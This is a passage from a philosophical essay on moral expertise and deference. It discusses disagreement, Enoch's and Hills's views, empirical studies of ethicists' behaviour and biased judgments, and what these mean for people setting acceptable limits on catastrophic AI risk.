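2. We are in this position on controversial moral questions, such as the death penalty, abortion and eating meat.
3. So we do not know the answers to those questions.

McGrath allows two exceptions. You may dismiss a dissenter if nearly everyone agrees with you, or if the experts do. The second exception explains how we can know that humans evolved from other species although many people deny it. Controversial moral questions lack a consensus by definition, and McGrath argues that we cannot appeal to experts on them because we have no independent check on who the experts are.

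Jason Decker and Daniel Groll object that McGrath's argument proves too much. Some pastors believe that the Earth is less than 10,000 years old and that God planted the fossils to make it look older. These pastors do not accept fossils as a check on who is right, so on her principles it seems that even biologists do not know the Earth is old. Cosker-Rowland replies that, other things being equal, we should prefer the theory that requires fewer new kinds of thing, and that young-earth believers seem to accept this rule too. The rule favours the biologists' theory, which does not need a God who plants evidence.

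The reply seems to work for fossils, but it would not help Ruth or Daniel, since neither believes in a kind of thing that the other does not. McGrath's argument is about knowledge, however, and we often take advice from people who don't have it. An adviser who was right 85 percent of the time on controversial questions might not *know* the answer to any of them, but would be well worth consulting.

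Philosophers disagree widely about moral theory. For the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers questioned around 1,800 of them. About 37 percent accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, which starts from what makes a good character. About 32 percent favoured deontology, which starts from duties and rights, and about 31 percent favoured consequentialism, on which only outcomes matter. The respondents came from every branch of philosophy, not only ethics. Still, if only one of these theories is correct, most of the respondents favoured a mistaken one.

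They agreed more on some practical questions. About three-quarters thought capital punishment was wrong, although they split almost evenly on eating meat. Disagreement about theory therefore does not always produce disagreement about cases.

### What disagreement about theory means for extinction

Dien Ho argues that moral experts, like physicists, do not need an agreed theory. Quantum mechanics and general relativity are incompatible, yet nobody denies that physics has experts. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, replies that physicists can tolerate competing theories when those theories predict the same observations. But people consult a moral expert when they disagree about whether a particular act is right, which is the moral equivalent of disagreeing about the observations.

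A good example is how to weigh extinction against ordinary deaths. In 1984 Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think that the biggest difference was between peace and the war that kills 99 percent. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because only the war that kills everyone would end human history.

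With 8 billion people alive, the war that leaves survivors kills 7.92 billion, and killing the survivors too adds 80 million deaths. If only those deaths count, most people are right. But if the survivors would have had 100 billion descendants, and preventing a life is as bad as ending one, then killing the last 1 percent is about 13 times worse than killing the other 99 percent.

The choice between these views would change a limit on AI risk. Ruth thinks the benefits of the planned system are worth 10 million lives. If she counts only people alive now, she should accept a chance of extinction of up to 1 in 800. If she adds the 100 billion future people and still puts the benefits at 10 million lives, her limit falls to about 1 in 10,800. In Kent's calculations about colliders, which covered the next billion years, counting future people lowered the limit by a factor of ten million. A deontologist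 who thinks nobody may impose such a risk without consent might reject both of Ruth's limits, and virtue ethics does not readily yield a number.

An ethicist's school of thought is also a poor guide to how much AI risk they would accept. Consequentialists disagree among themselves about whether preventing someone from ever existing is a loss, and a deontologist may think we have strong duties to future generations. But ethicists from both schools could probably agree that a 1 in 10 chance of killing everyone is too high for almost any benefit. Their disagreement matters more for choosing a precise limit than for rejecting the worst risks.

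### What is odd about moral deference

Even if somebody had better moral judgment and the rest of us could tell, we might still hesitate to adopt their views. In *Sarah McGrath*, a podcast interview by Pierson and Gibert, McGrath describes a man who thinks eating meat seems fine but calls himself a vegetarian because his wife told him it was immoral. His deference seems strange, though it would not if he had turned left because his wife had a better sense of direction.

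McGrath calls the man's attitude pure moral deference, because he knows everything his wife knows about farming and relies only on her moral judgment. Deference is impure when the other person knows more of the facts. For example, a student may accept a history professor's view of which Nazi was the worst because the professor knows what each of them did.

On his blog, *Philosophy, et cetera*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell warns that people can easily slip from impure deference into pure deference without noticing. He argues that doctors and scientists know how large a risk is but are not experts on when a risk of that size is justified, and that people who simply follow their advice also adopt their unexamined values. Chappell expects those values to be too cautious, leading doctors to oppose useful trials in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. That expectation reflects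 his own moral views, and technical researchers who enjoy building AI systems might err in the other direction. Either way, a minister who asks an engineer whether a system is "safe enough" is asking both how large the risk is and how much risk is acceptable.

Philosophers have offered several explanations of why pure moral deference seems odd. Julia Driver considered in 2006 whether it threatens our autonomy, since perhaps a moral judgment has to be one's own. She noted that borrowed judgments about art raise the same worry. It also seems odd to call a film moving only because a critic did, yet art critics may know more than the rest of us. And people don't necessarily give up their autonomy by taking advice, provided that they choose the adviser and can stop listening.

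Alison Hills thinks that we can gain moral knowledge by trusting a reliable person, but that we do not gain understanding. To understand why something is wrong, in Hills's account, a person must be able to do the following:

- follow someone else's explanation of why it is wrong, and give an explanation in their own words;
- work out from the reasons that it is wrong, and supply the right reasons when told that it is wrong;
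- do both of these last things in cases that are similar but not identical.

Hills thinks that moral understanding involves abilities, which we acquire through practice, much as we learn to swim. She also thinks that understanding affects the moral worth of what we do. A shopkeeper who gives customers the right change only because a friend said it was right does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

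Her view has practical consequences for anyone who sets a limit on risk. An official might adopt a limit of 1 in a million on the risk of extinction because a trusted ethicist recommended it. A developer might then ask about a system that would kill nobody but might leave humanity permanently under the control of a small group. If the official understands why the ethicist chose that limit, she may be able to work out an answer, but otherwise she has to go back and ask the ethicist.

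However, Hills accepts that people with poor moral judgment may do better to follow someone else's than to rely on their own. Similarly, somebody with a weakness for drink should not necessarily copy a temperate person who stops after one glass, because he may fail to stop. In *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), Chappell accepts that understanding is valuable and that testimony does not provide it, but he does not think this makes relying on testimony bad, since a person who lacks understanding is no worse off for having the right answer.

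Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, argues that moral deference is common and sensible. In one of her examples, a couple planning a wedding wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more. They ask a friend, partly because they would benefit from one of the answers and do not trust themselves to be impartial. The friend may also be better at spotting unfairness, as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays. Sliwa thinks the vegetarian cases seem odd for other reasons. Eating meat is so controversial that it is hard to be confident a friend is reliable about it.

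Davia and Palmira (2015) offer a related explanation in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*. They suggest that moral deference arouses suspicion because we usually see the other person as our equal on the question. In McGrath's comparison, it would be strange for one person to defer to another about the weather when both are looking out of the same window. Davia and Palmira's explanation leaves room for deference to a real moral expert, though we would first have to recognise one.

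In *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, Knutzen thinks that how we sustain a moral belief matters much more than how we acquire it. It is not troubling to believe for 20 years, on someone else's word, that arctic foxes live in Kamchatka. But if a friend tells you that hunting them to extinction is wrong, and 20 years later your friend's word is still your only reason for believing it, something has gone wrong. On this view, deference is easiest to justify when a decision is urgent, and we should think the question through when we have time. A government could do the same by adopting an expert's limit provisionally and reviewing the reasons later.

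### Enoch's argument in numbers

David Enoch gives the strongest reason to defer. In *Moral Deference* he argues that we have a duty to minimise the risk of doing wrong, at least when other things are equal, so we are sometimes morally required to defer to a moral expert. Knutzen says that refusing to defer can be reckless. Wanting to think for yourself seems a poor excuse for taking a greater risk of wronging somebody else.

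Suppose Nadia runs a shelter and often has to decide whether to break a resident's confidence to protect someone else. Each time, one answer is right, and choosing the other wrongs one person. Nadia chooses correctly 70 percent of the time, and her colleague Omar does so 85 percent of the time. Over 100 decisions, Nadia would wrong 30 people by relying on her own judgment and 15 by relying on Omar's.

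It is tempting to say that going her own way wrongs 15 extra people, but they are not simply added to the 15 whom Omar would have wronged. If their mistakes are independent of each other, 100 decisions would divide like this on average:

| | Omar is right | Omar is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Nadia is right** | 59.5 | 10.5 |
| **Nadia is wrong** | 25.5 | 4.5 |

Nadia wrongs about 25 people whom Omar would have treated rightly if she follows her own judgment. She also treats about 10 people rightly whom she would have wronged by deferring to him. Those 10 could complain if she deferred, but nobody knows in advance who they are. Before the decision, each person faces a 30 percent chance of being wronged if Nadia decides alone and a 15 percent chance if she defers, so each has good reason to want her to defer.

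Enoch's proviso that other things be equal matters here, because if Nadia's mistakes usually caused embarrassment while Omar's usually put someone in hospital, she might do less harm by trusting herself. Deferring may also leave her with less of the understanding that Hills values, although she could reduce that loss by asking Omar for his reasons. Howell (2014), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, accepts that it would be better to reach moral knowledge without deferring, but says that the risk of acting impermissibly might almost always outweigh this.

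The credentials problem is more serious, because someone has to establish that Omar is right 85 percent of the time. Suppose Nadia thinks it equally likely that he is just a confident talker whose answers are no better than a coin toss. She should then expect him to be right 67.5 percent of the time, which is slightly worse than her own record. Deferring would be the safer choice only if she were more than about 57 percent sure that he was as reliable as claimed. If she overestimates her own judgment, as many people do, she will ask for more proof than she should.

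Now suppose Nadia becomes a minister and has to decide whether to allow an AI project that puts all 60 million people in her country at risk. If a wrong decision would wrong all of them, she would wrong an expected 18 million people by relying on her own judgment and 9 million by relying on Omar's. Enoch's argument may seem even stronger here than at the shelter, because far more people are at risk.

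But the 85 percent figure came from decisions about confidences, and Omar may have no special insight into catastrophic risk. There also won't be 100 decisions over which his advantage can show, and a mistake in this one would affect everyone at once.

The 60 million people have also not chosen Omar. Nadia has worked with him for years, but most of them have never heard of him and may reasonably rate his judgment no higher than hers. They cannot opt out of the project, whereas a person who takes a friend's advice can stop taking it. Enoch's duty falls on the person who makes the decision, so it may require Nadia to listen to Omar, but it does not explain why millions of other people must accept what he says. That would require a reason for them to accept Nadia's authority.

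### Moral theory and the costs of each position

Cholbi argues that a moral expert must also know the correct or best moral theory, which would make experts even harder to find. He gives two reasons. First, the theory explains why particular judgments are true, so someone without it lacks part of what an expert should know. Second, an expert has to give advice that other people have good reason to trust. People usually seek an expert when they are confused or when their shared judgments don't settle the question, and Cholbi thinks only someone who can appeal to a theory can help them.

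He illustrates this with particularism, the view that morality has no general principles and that a consideration counting against one act may count in favour of another. A wise particularist might judge every case correctly. But she could not explain her advice by appealing to a principle or comparing cases in the usual way, so people who consulted her would not know how far to trust it.

If one of the three theories is correct, at most about 37 percent of the philosophers in the PhilPapers survey favoured the theory that Cholbi thinks an expert must know. But one of his comparisons suggests a less demanding standard. He says a skilled woodworker may not know the physics of wood but does know general principles about how wood behaves. A moral adviser might similarly know that consent matters more when the danger is greater, or that irreversible losses deserve extra caution, without knowing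 which theory explains why. Such principles could help someone draft a limit on risk, although they would not give Ruth and Daniel an exact number.

Almassi (2019), in *Skepticism and Pluralism on Ethics Expertise*, recommends a pluralist view, on which there are several kinds of ethics expertise suited to different jobs. Almassi thinks sceptics make ethics expertise look less plausible than it is by wrongly assuming that it must be a single thing, that it is the same as the expertise of professional ethicists, and that if it exists, other people must defer to it.

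Cholbi reports Driver's point that a fluent speaker, a grammarian and a poet may all be experts in the same language, though each may be poor at what the others do well. In the same way, one person might be good at analysing Ruth and Daniel's arguments, another at noticing whom they had forgotten, and a third at getting them to listen to each other. A committee on AI risk could use all three. Driver's comparison makes it much easier to believe that experts in ethics exist, but none of these skills settles which limit the committee should choose.

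Mintz-Woo's weak moral experts could not tell the committee either, but he thinks they can still help by supplying valid arguments, whose conclusions follow from their premises. Moral philosophers can do this because they know the main theories and can work out their less obvious implications. Only a strong expert could say which of those arguments are also sound, meaning that their premises are true.

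Mintz-Woo describes a division of labour between philosophers and the public. The political philosopher Avner de Shalit had suggested that philosophers gather moral views from ordinary people, perhaps by talking to them on the bus, and use them to build theories. Mintz-Woo would reverse the order. Philosophers would work out what each theory implies and publish the results in a form people can understand. Members of the public would then compare the theories and their implications, and each would decide which theory to accept in the light of their own values.

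A philosopher could tell Ruth that if she ignores future people, she has to say that killing the last 1 percent of humanity is much less bad than killing the other 99 percent. The philosopher could also tell Daniel that if preventing a life is as bad as ending one, a couple who decide not to have a child may seem to have done something terrible. Either of them might then change their mind, or might keep their view and accept what it implies.

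This kind of help largely avoids the credentials problem. People who disagree completely about extinction can still agree on whether a conclusion follows from its premises, so they can check a philosopher's reasoning without first settling who is right about morality. The philosopher's choice of which implications to mention is harder to check. A philosopher who told Ruth about every awkward consequence of her view, but never mentioned the couple to Daniel, could mislead them both using only valid arguments.

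Mintz-Woo thinks that a philosopher can reasonably argue for one theory if other people will argue for its rivals. A philosopher who is the only one on a committee, as Warnock was, should instead explain where the theories agree and differ. His proposal also depends on the public having access to philosophers' work, much of which is expensive to read, and caring enough to engage with it. He offers it as an account of how individuals can form better moral beliefs, not as a procedure for making policy.

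## How ethicists behave: studies since 2009

The Bioethics Today blog post *Are ethicists more or less ethical* says students often assume that a professional ethicist must have good character. Aristotle thought the whole aim of studying ethics was to become good. If ethicists behaved better than other people, the public would have some reason to trust them with decisions it cannot check. Conduct is also easier to study than moral judgment, because people can agree on whether somebody returned a library book even if they disagree about extinction.

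Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, published the first quantitative study of ethicists' conduct in 2009. He did most of his later work on the subject with Joshua Rust of Stetson University.

### Books, votes and emails

In the 2009 study, Schwitzgebel compared how often ethics books and other philosophy books went missing from libraries. He chose 275 fairly obscure books, which mostly specialists would borrow, and looked them up in the online catalogues of 32 leading academic libraries. Of the ethics books that were off the shelf, 8.5 percent were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7 percent of the other philosophy books. The difference was only about 22 books, and the catalogues do not show who had them, so students rather than ethicists may have been responsible.

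Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, bring this result together with those of their later studies, some of which appear here:

| Measure | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes cast per year | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Replied to a student's email | 62% | 59% | 58% |
| Paid the conference fee | 74% | 76% | not studied |
| Left a cup behind at a talk | 17% | 18% | not studied |
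| Left rubbish behind at a talk | 12% | 12% | not studied |

The voting data come from public records in five American states. Political scientists voted 10 to 15 percent more often than the other groups, so differences between professions can show up in these records.

The emails were fakes. Schwitzgebel and Rust wrote to professors as if they were undergraduates, asking about office hours, a forthcoming course or the name of the undergraduate adviser. They sent more than 3,000 of these messages, and the small differences in reply rates could easily be due to chance. (They discuss elsewhere whether it was right to deceive the professors.)

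The figures on fees cover people who appeared on the programme of an American Philosophical Association conference between 2006 and 2008, when the association could not make them pay. About a quarter of the ethicists and about a quarter of the other philosophers did not pay. Observers at the association's meetings also recorded whether people talked during presentations or let the door slam, and found no clear difference between ethics sessions and others. Audiences at sessions on environmental ethics left less rubbish, but only 67 people attended those sessions.

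Philosophers' opinions of their colleagues were slightly more favourable to ethicists. Schwitzgebel and Rust offered chocolate to people at a conference for rating the conduct of one ethicist and one specialist in metaphysics or the theory of knowledge in their department, both chosen alphabetically. Forty-four percent rated the ethicist higher and 30 percent lower. However, Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013) report in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason* that this lead came mainly from respondents who worked on ethics themselves. Other philosophers split about evenly between rating the ethicist better, worse and the same. Moral philosophers also gave the more flattering answers in the international survey about philosophers' moral judgment.

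### Stricter opinions and similar dinners

In 2009 Schwitzgebel and Rust sent a questionnaire to 980 professors in the same five states. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011) reports replies from 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments. Respondents first rated how good or bad various actions were, then reported what they did themselves.

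Sixty percent of ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45 percent of other philosophers and 19 percent of the other professors. But 37 percent of ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33 percent of other philosophers and 45 percent of the other professors.

Ethicists were 15 percentage points more likely than other philosophers to condemn eating meat but no less likely to have just eaten it. This comparison is more informative than the ethicists' figures alone, which do not prove that any ethicist was a hypocrite. The 60% who condemned eating meat and the 37% who had just eaten it could have been entirely different people, because the two figures add up to less than 100%.

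Ethicists reported eating meat at fewer meals per week, 4.1 on average against 4.6 for other philosophers and 5.3 for professors in other fields. But respondents seem to have fudged this answer, since their weekly totals did not fit what they said about their last dinner.

The results on charity are harder to interpret. Only 9 percent of ethicists thought that a typical professor need not give anything, compared with about a quarter of each of the other groups. Two-thirds of ethicists said they had given at least 3 percent of their income, which was similar to professors outside philosophy and well above the 42 percent of other philosophers. To test generosity directly, Schwitzgebel and Rust promised half of the people they contacted that a completed questionnaire would earn a $10 donation to charity. The offer clearly affected only the other philosophers, the group that reported giving least,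 whose response rate rose from 59 to 67 percent. Ethicists responded at a rate of 59 percent with or without the offer. Rust and Schwitzgebel do not put much weight on either measure.

They also looked for dishonesty in the answers themselves. Fifty-six percent of ethicists gave at least one suspicious answer, the same as other philosophers.

Schwitzgebel and Rust also tested whether ethicists lived up to their own principles more consistently than other professors. They calculated how closely people's opinions matched their conduct, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. The overall match was 0.20 for ethicists, 0.24 for other philosophers and 0.16 for professors outside philosophy, and these differences could be due to chance. Ethicists had the closest match on voting but the loosest on charity.

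### The combined result and its limits

Schwitzgebel and Rust pooled 17 of their measures to look for small differences that single studies might miss. Ethicists lapsed in 1,763 of 8,477 observations (20.8 percent), and other philosophers in 2,022 of 9,568 (21.1 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.5 percentage points fewer lapses among ethicists to 0.8 points more. Weighting each measure equally produced a similar result, 30.1 percent for ethicists and 31.0 percent for other philosophers.

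This is good evidence that the two groups hardly differ on average in what Schwitzgebel and Rust measured. They admit that their measures are a "hodge-podge" of whatever was convenient to count, and that some assume controversial duties, such as avoiding meat. They did not study whether ethicists speak more gently to their children or are better at resisting a false ideology. Ethicists may behave better in some unmeasured ways and worse in others.

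More than a quarter of the observations of ethicists concern cups and rubbish left in conference rooms. Someone who leaves a coffee cup under a chair might still refuse a bribe. To know whether ethicists could be trusted to set a limit on catastrophic risk, we would want to know how they behave when the right answer would cost them money or anger an employer, and few of these studies come close to measuring that. One exception may be Schwitzgebel's work on Germany in the 1930s. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2021) lists joining the Nazi party among the matters on which Schwitzgebel and Rust found ethicists no better than other professors, though the two had earlier called the data on this preliminary.

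### Germany and China

All of this work came from one research group, and Schwitzgebel and Rust wanted other people to check it. For *The moral behavior of ethics professors* (2019), Schönegger and Wagner sent a similar questionnaire to professors in German-speaking countries and received 417 replies. Ethicists again reported behaving no better overall than other professors. Their opinions were not consistently stricter this time, and on some issues they were more lenient. The clearest exception was vegetarianism, where ethicists had stricter views and also reported acting on them.

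*The moral behavior of ethics professors* (Hou, Ding and Yu, 2022) repeated the study in mainland China, adding questions about lying, broken appointments and conduct at flag-raising ceremonies to reflect Confucian virtues. It found no differences between the groups on the new questions or on most of the old ones. Only 5 of the 368 respondents rated eating meat as bad, but ethicists reported eating it at about five meals a week, compared with between six and seven for professors outside philosophy.

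Chinese ethicists were also much more likely to pay their dues to an academic society (76 percent, compared with about 43 percent of the other two groups). Hou and colleagues take this as support for the view that ethical reflection improves conduct. But their figures make that doubtful, because only 55 percent of ethicists rated paying dues as morally good, compared with 70.5 percent of professors outside philosophy. Something other than moral opinions, such as different rules in different societies, probably explains why ethicists paid more often.

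Neither replication observed anyone's conduct directly. The Chinese one also had a response rate of 8 percent, and ethicists were about three times as likely to reply as other professors, so the respondents may not have been typical. Both replications broadly support the American finding about conduct, but the finding that ethicists hold stricter views seems to depend more on the country and the issue.

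### What one class can do

The effects of studying ethics may be hard to detect in ethicists, since most of them settled their habits long ago. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer studied students instead in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020). Cokelet and Singer expected a class on the ethics of eating meat to change what students ate, but Schwitzgebel expected no detectable effect.

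Researchers divided 1,332 students on introductory philosophy courses into two groups. One group read an article against eating meat, discussed it for 50 minutes and received a link to an optional video. The other did the same with material on giving to charity. The researchers obtained campus meal-card records for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52 percent of each group's purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45 percent in the group that had studied eating meat and stayed at 52 percent in the charity group.

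Schwitzgebel had been wrong. The drop seems to have come from many students eating a little less meat, since only one appeared to have become vegetarian. It lasted at least several weeks. In a follow-up that used students who had not taken the class as the comparison group, the figure fell from 51 to 42 percent. Schwitzgebel and colleagues also describe an experiment on economics students by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante, in which a talk on meat's effects on health and the climate reduced meat purchases by about 4 percentage points. That effect had largely disappeared by the end of the academic year.

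Students in the first experiment also received restaurant vouchers, but 90 percent of those who used them bought meat, whichever class they had taken. Reading about charity did not make students more willing to give up luxuries, and may have made them less willing. The psychologist Nina Strohminger said in Scientific American that she could not rule out some unknown factor behind the fall in meat purchases.

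It is also unclear what persuaded the students. Their opinions about meat were only weakly related to what they bought. The teaching assistants who led the discussions of meat in the first experiment were all vegetarians, and Schwitzgebel suspects that their example, or that of classmates, did more than the arguments. His co-authors give reasoning more credit. If he is right, the students changed their behavior mostly because of the people around them, which would tell us little about anyone's moral expertise.

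The result is compatible with the findings about professors. Ethicists may have made any changes to their behavior while they were still students. They may also aim to behave about as well as the people around them, in which case new arguments would change their opinions but not their conduct.

### Four hypotheses about moral reflection

Schwitzgebel and Rust set out four simple hypotheses about how philosophical reflection affects people. Each makes a different prediction about how ethicists compare with similar professors.

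| Hypothesis | Conduct | Grasp of moral truths | Match between opinions and conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection improves conduct | Better | Better | Closer |
| Reflection is inert | Same | Same | Same |
| Reflection rationalises what people do anyway | Same or worse | Possibly worse | Closer |
| Reflection discovers truths but does not move the discoverer | Same | Better | Possibly looser |

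The evidence counts against the first hypothesis, since ethicists did not behave better overall. But Rust and Schwitzgebel suggest that ethicists may improve only in the areas they study professionally, which would explain why audiences at environmental ethics sessions were tidier. Another possible explanation is that tidy people are more likely to take up environmental ethics.

The second view fits the findings on conduct but does not seem to fit American ethicists' stricter opinions. A defender could say that people who are already strict choose to study ethics. The class experiment is harder to reconcile with this view, unless example or emotion caused the whole effect.

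If the third hypothesis were right, ethicists who like meat would use their skill to convince themselves that eating it is fine. The American ethicists were more likely than other professors to condemn it, so their opinions do not seem to be just excuses for their habits. Rationalisation may still happen in other cases. Rust and Schwitzgebel suggest that reflection might do as much harm as good, since it can lead a person to vote but can also help them cleverly justify keeping a library book.

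The fourth fits the American data best, but only if the stricter opinions are true. A philosopher who sees nothing wrong with eating meat could say that ethicists had reached a mistaken conclusion and were sensible not to act on it. The surveys can't show which description is right, because they recorded what people thought and did, not whether their opinions were correct.

All these predictions assume that ethicists reflect more than other professors and would otherwise behave about as well. Neither assumption is certain. Rust and Schwitzgebel imagine that some people take up ethics because they lack the strong moral feelings that guide everybody else, and that reflection brings their conduct up to the average. In that case, reflection would improve ethicists' behavior even though they would look no better than anyone else.

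Rust and Schwitzgebel also suggest that much everyday moral thinking is about what we can get away with. Someone relaxing on the couch while their spouse washes the dishes knows that it would be better to help, and is wondering whether it is permissible not to. Careful thought might lead them to help about as often as it excuses them, so they would become more accurate about what is permissible without behaving better overall. How much catastrophic risk to accept is also a question about what is permissible. If the suggestion is right, ethicists could be unusually good at answering such questions even though they behave about as well as other people. Rust and Schwitzgebel offer it only as a possibility, and decline to choose between it and the other explanations.

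### The doctor who smokes

A common reply to these studies is that a doctor who smokes still knows medicine. Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us* (2019) notes that Schönegger and Wagner open with the German philosopher Max Scheler's similar remark that signposts do not walk in the direction they point. Schwitzgebel calls modern philosophical ethics "cheeseburger ethics", after a hypothetical professor who argues for vegetarianism, then gets a burger at the cafeteria.

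The reply is right about arguments. An argument against factory farming is no worse because the professor making it eats meat, just as the evidence that smoking causes cancer does not depend on who presents it. Eating meat may even count slightly in the professor's favour. Singer warned that a liking for meat could bias people's judgment of whether to eat it, and a person who enjoys meat but still condemns eating it has apparently resisted that bias.

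Some philosophers would deny that moral knowledge is like medical knowledge in this respect. Ryle thought that knowing right from wrong involves caring about it. Hou and colleagues quote a stronger claim by the Ming dynasty Confucian philosopher Wang Shouren, who held that people who do not act on a moral truth do not really know it. On Wang's view, the professor with the burger is not an expert. That seems too strict, since most of us have done something we knew was wrong.

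A more practical difficulty is the credentials problem, which is that outsiders struggle to recognise moral expertise. A doctor who smokes does not face this problem. If ethicists behaved noticeably better than other people, that could have been indirect evidence that they understood something others did not. The studies do not show that ethicists lack such understanding, but they remove one sign by which outsiders might have recognised it.

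These studies do more damage to claims to authority that rest on trustworthiness. Suppose the doctor takes money from a tobacco company instead of smoking. The doctor knows just as much as before, but a patient would be foolish to rely on the doctor's word that a new brand of cigarette is safe. If an ethicist publishes a full argument for limiting the risk of extinction to 1 in a million, readers can judge the argument for themselves, and the ethicist's character hardly matters. Character matters more if the ethicist has the final say on the limit and can settle hard cases in private, because other people then have to trust the ethicist. The studies count against giving ethicists that power on the grounds that they are more conscientious than other people.

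On most measures, ethicists behaved about as well as the people around them, so the studies give no reason to trust them less than engineers or civil servants. But the studies suggest that an ethicist who helps set a limit on AI risk should have to follow the same rules as everyone else about owning shares in AI companies or taking fees from them.

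## How ethicists judge: experiments since 2012

Ethicists may be better judges of what is right even if they behave no better than their colleagues. There are no agreed answers to check their judgments against, so psychologists and philosophers have tested whether those judgments change for reasons irrelevant to the case.

### The expertise defence

Moral philosophers often treat judgments about imaginary cases as evidence. In one famous case, a doctor could save five patients by killing a healthy one and giving them the organs. Most people immediately judge that this would be wrong. Philosophers call such an immediate judgment an intuition, and they use this one as an objection to theories on which only the total outcome matters.

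From the 1990s onwards, experimenters found that laypeople's moral intuitions vary with the wording of a case and with which case they read first. Many philosophers replied that the experimenters had tested the wrong people, mostly undergraduates, just as the public's unreliable intuitions about infinite series are no reason to distrust mathematicians. According to this reply, known as the expertise defence, trained philosophers largely escape the biases found in lay judgment. In *Moral intuitions*, Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out that the defence makes two factual claims: that philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's, and that they are better.

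Researchers can use order effects and framing effects to test the second claim without knowing the moral answers. An order effect is a change in judgment caused by the order in which cases are presented, and a framing effect is a change caused by wording alone. For example, a surgeon can say that 90 out of 100 patients survive an operation or that 10 out of 100 die. If a patient thinks the operation is worth the risk on the first description but not on the second, one of those judgments is wrong, even if we don't know which.

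Researchers usually divide people into groups at random and give each group a different version of the questions. The groups should be alike on average, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, researchers attribute the difference to the version.

### Trolleys in two orders

Eric Schwitzgebel, who ran the studies of ethicists' conduct, studied moral judgment with the Harvard psychologist Fiery Cushman. For *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012), they gave philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of imaginary cases in different orders. Some were versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In Switch, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, the bystander can stop it only by pushing someone into its path. Other pairs compared a drunk driver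 who hits a tree with one who hits a girl, or snatching a drowning person's life vest with failing to offer one.

All the groups showed order effects of similar size. *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios* (Schwitzgebel, 2011) reports that the effects were, if anything, slightly larger among philosophers, including those with doctorates in ethics.

The order of the cases also seemed to affect which principles philosophers accepted afterwards. The doctrine of double effect says that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving others. Sixty-two percent of philosophers endorsed it if they had read Switch before Push, but only 46 percent did if they had read Push first. People without philosophical training did not adjust their principles in this way. Perhaps the philosophers used their skill to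 fit their principles to judgments that the order of the cases had partly shaped. If so, an ethicist who drafts a general rule about risk could write one that partly reflects how the examples happened to be presented.

### A larger study with time to reflect

Schwitzgebel and Cushman then tested expertise under conditions meant to favour it, in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015). They emailed members of American philosophy departments and comparable departments that they had not contacted before. They analysed replies from 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them doctorates, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. The philosophers included 104 professors who specialised in ethics.

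Half of the participants were told to reflect before answering, by thinking of arguments for and against their first reaction and considering how they would respond to variants of the case or to "different ways of describing the case". They then had to wait at least 15 seconds. Their median time on the first trolley case was 98 seconds, compared with 49 seconds for the other participants.

Everyone rated the Switch case and one other trolley case on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 meaning neither. The other case was either Push or Drop, in which a lever opens a trapdoor and drops a person into the trolley's path. Across all participants, the average rating for Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. The order of the cases therefore affected whether people leaned towards thinking it good or bad to sacrifice one person to save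 five.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no clear sign that philosophers were less affected by the order of the cases than other academics, and no sign that reflection reduced the effect. Among specialists in ethics, 26 percent gave the two trolley cases the same rating when Switch came first, and 56 percent did when it came second. Among other philosophers, the figures were 42 and 52 percent. The comparison included only 99 specialists, so their larger shift may be due to chance.

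One of the earlier results did not hold up. Philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect at about the same rate whether they read Switch first (59 percent) or second (62 percent). The evidence that order affects philosophers' principles is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it affects their judgments of cases.

### The meltdown

The same participants faced two choices about large numbers of lives. In one, a nuclear meltdown was expected to kill 600 people, and they had to choose between two programs. Some participants read about the programs in these terms:

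- **Program A:** 200 people will be saved.
- **Program B:** there is a 1/3 probability that all 600 will be saved and a 2/3 probability that nobody will be.

Other participants read that 400 people would die under Program A, while Program B offered a 1/3 probability that nobody would die and a 2/3 probability that all 600 would. The programs are the same in both versions. A second case involved a disease expected to kill 800 people, with a choice between saving 200 for certain and a 1/4 probability of saving everyone. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had made this kind of problem famous in 1981.

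Each participant saw both cases, one in each wording. The table shows how many chose the gamble in the first case they saw. It combines the disease and meltdown cases because the effect of the wording did not detectably differ between them.

| | "Die" wording | "Saved" wording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Philosophers** | 79% | 32% | 47 points |
| **Other academics** | 83% | 43% | 40 points |

Whether or not the gamble is the right choice, the philosophers did about as well as they would have by tossing a coin. If the gamble is wrong, 79 percent of those who read one wording and 32 percent of those who read the other chose wrongly, an average of 55.5 percent. If it is right, 21 percent and 68 percent chose wrongly, an average of 44.5 percent.

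The other academics' average error would be 63 percent if the gamble is wrong, which is higher than the philosophers', and 37 percent if it is right, which is lower. The difference in the size of the framing effect could easily be due to chance, and we cannot tell from it which group judged better.

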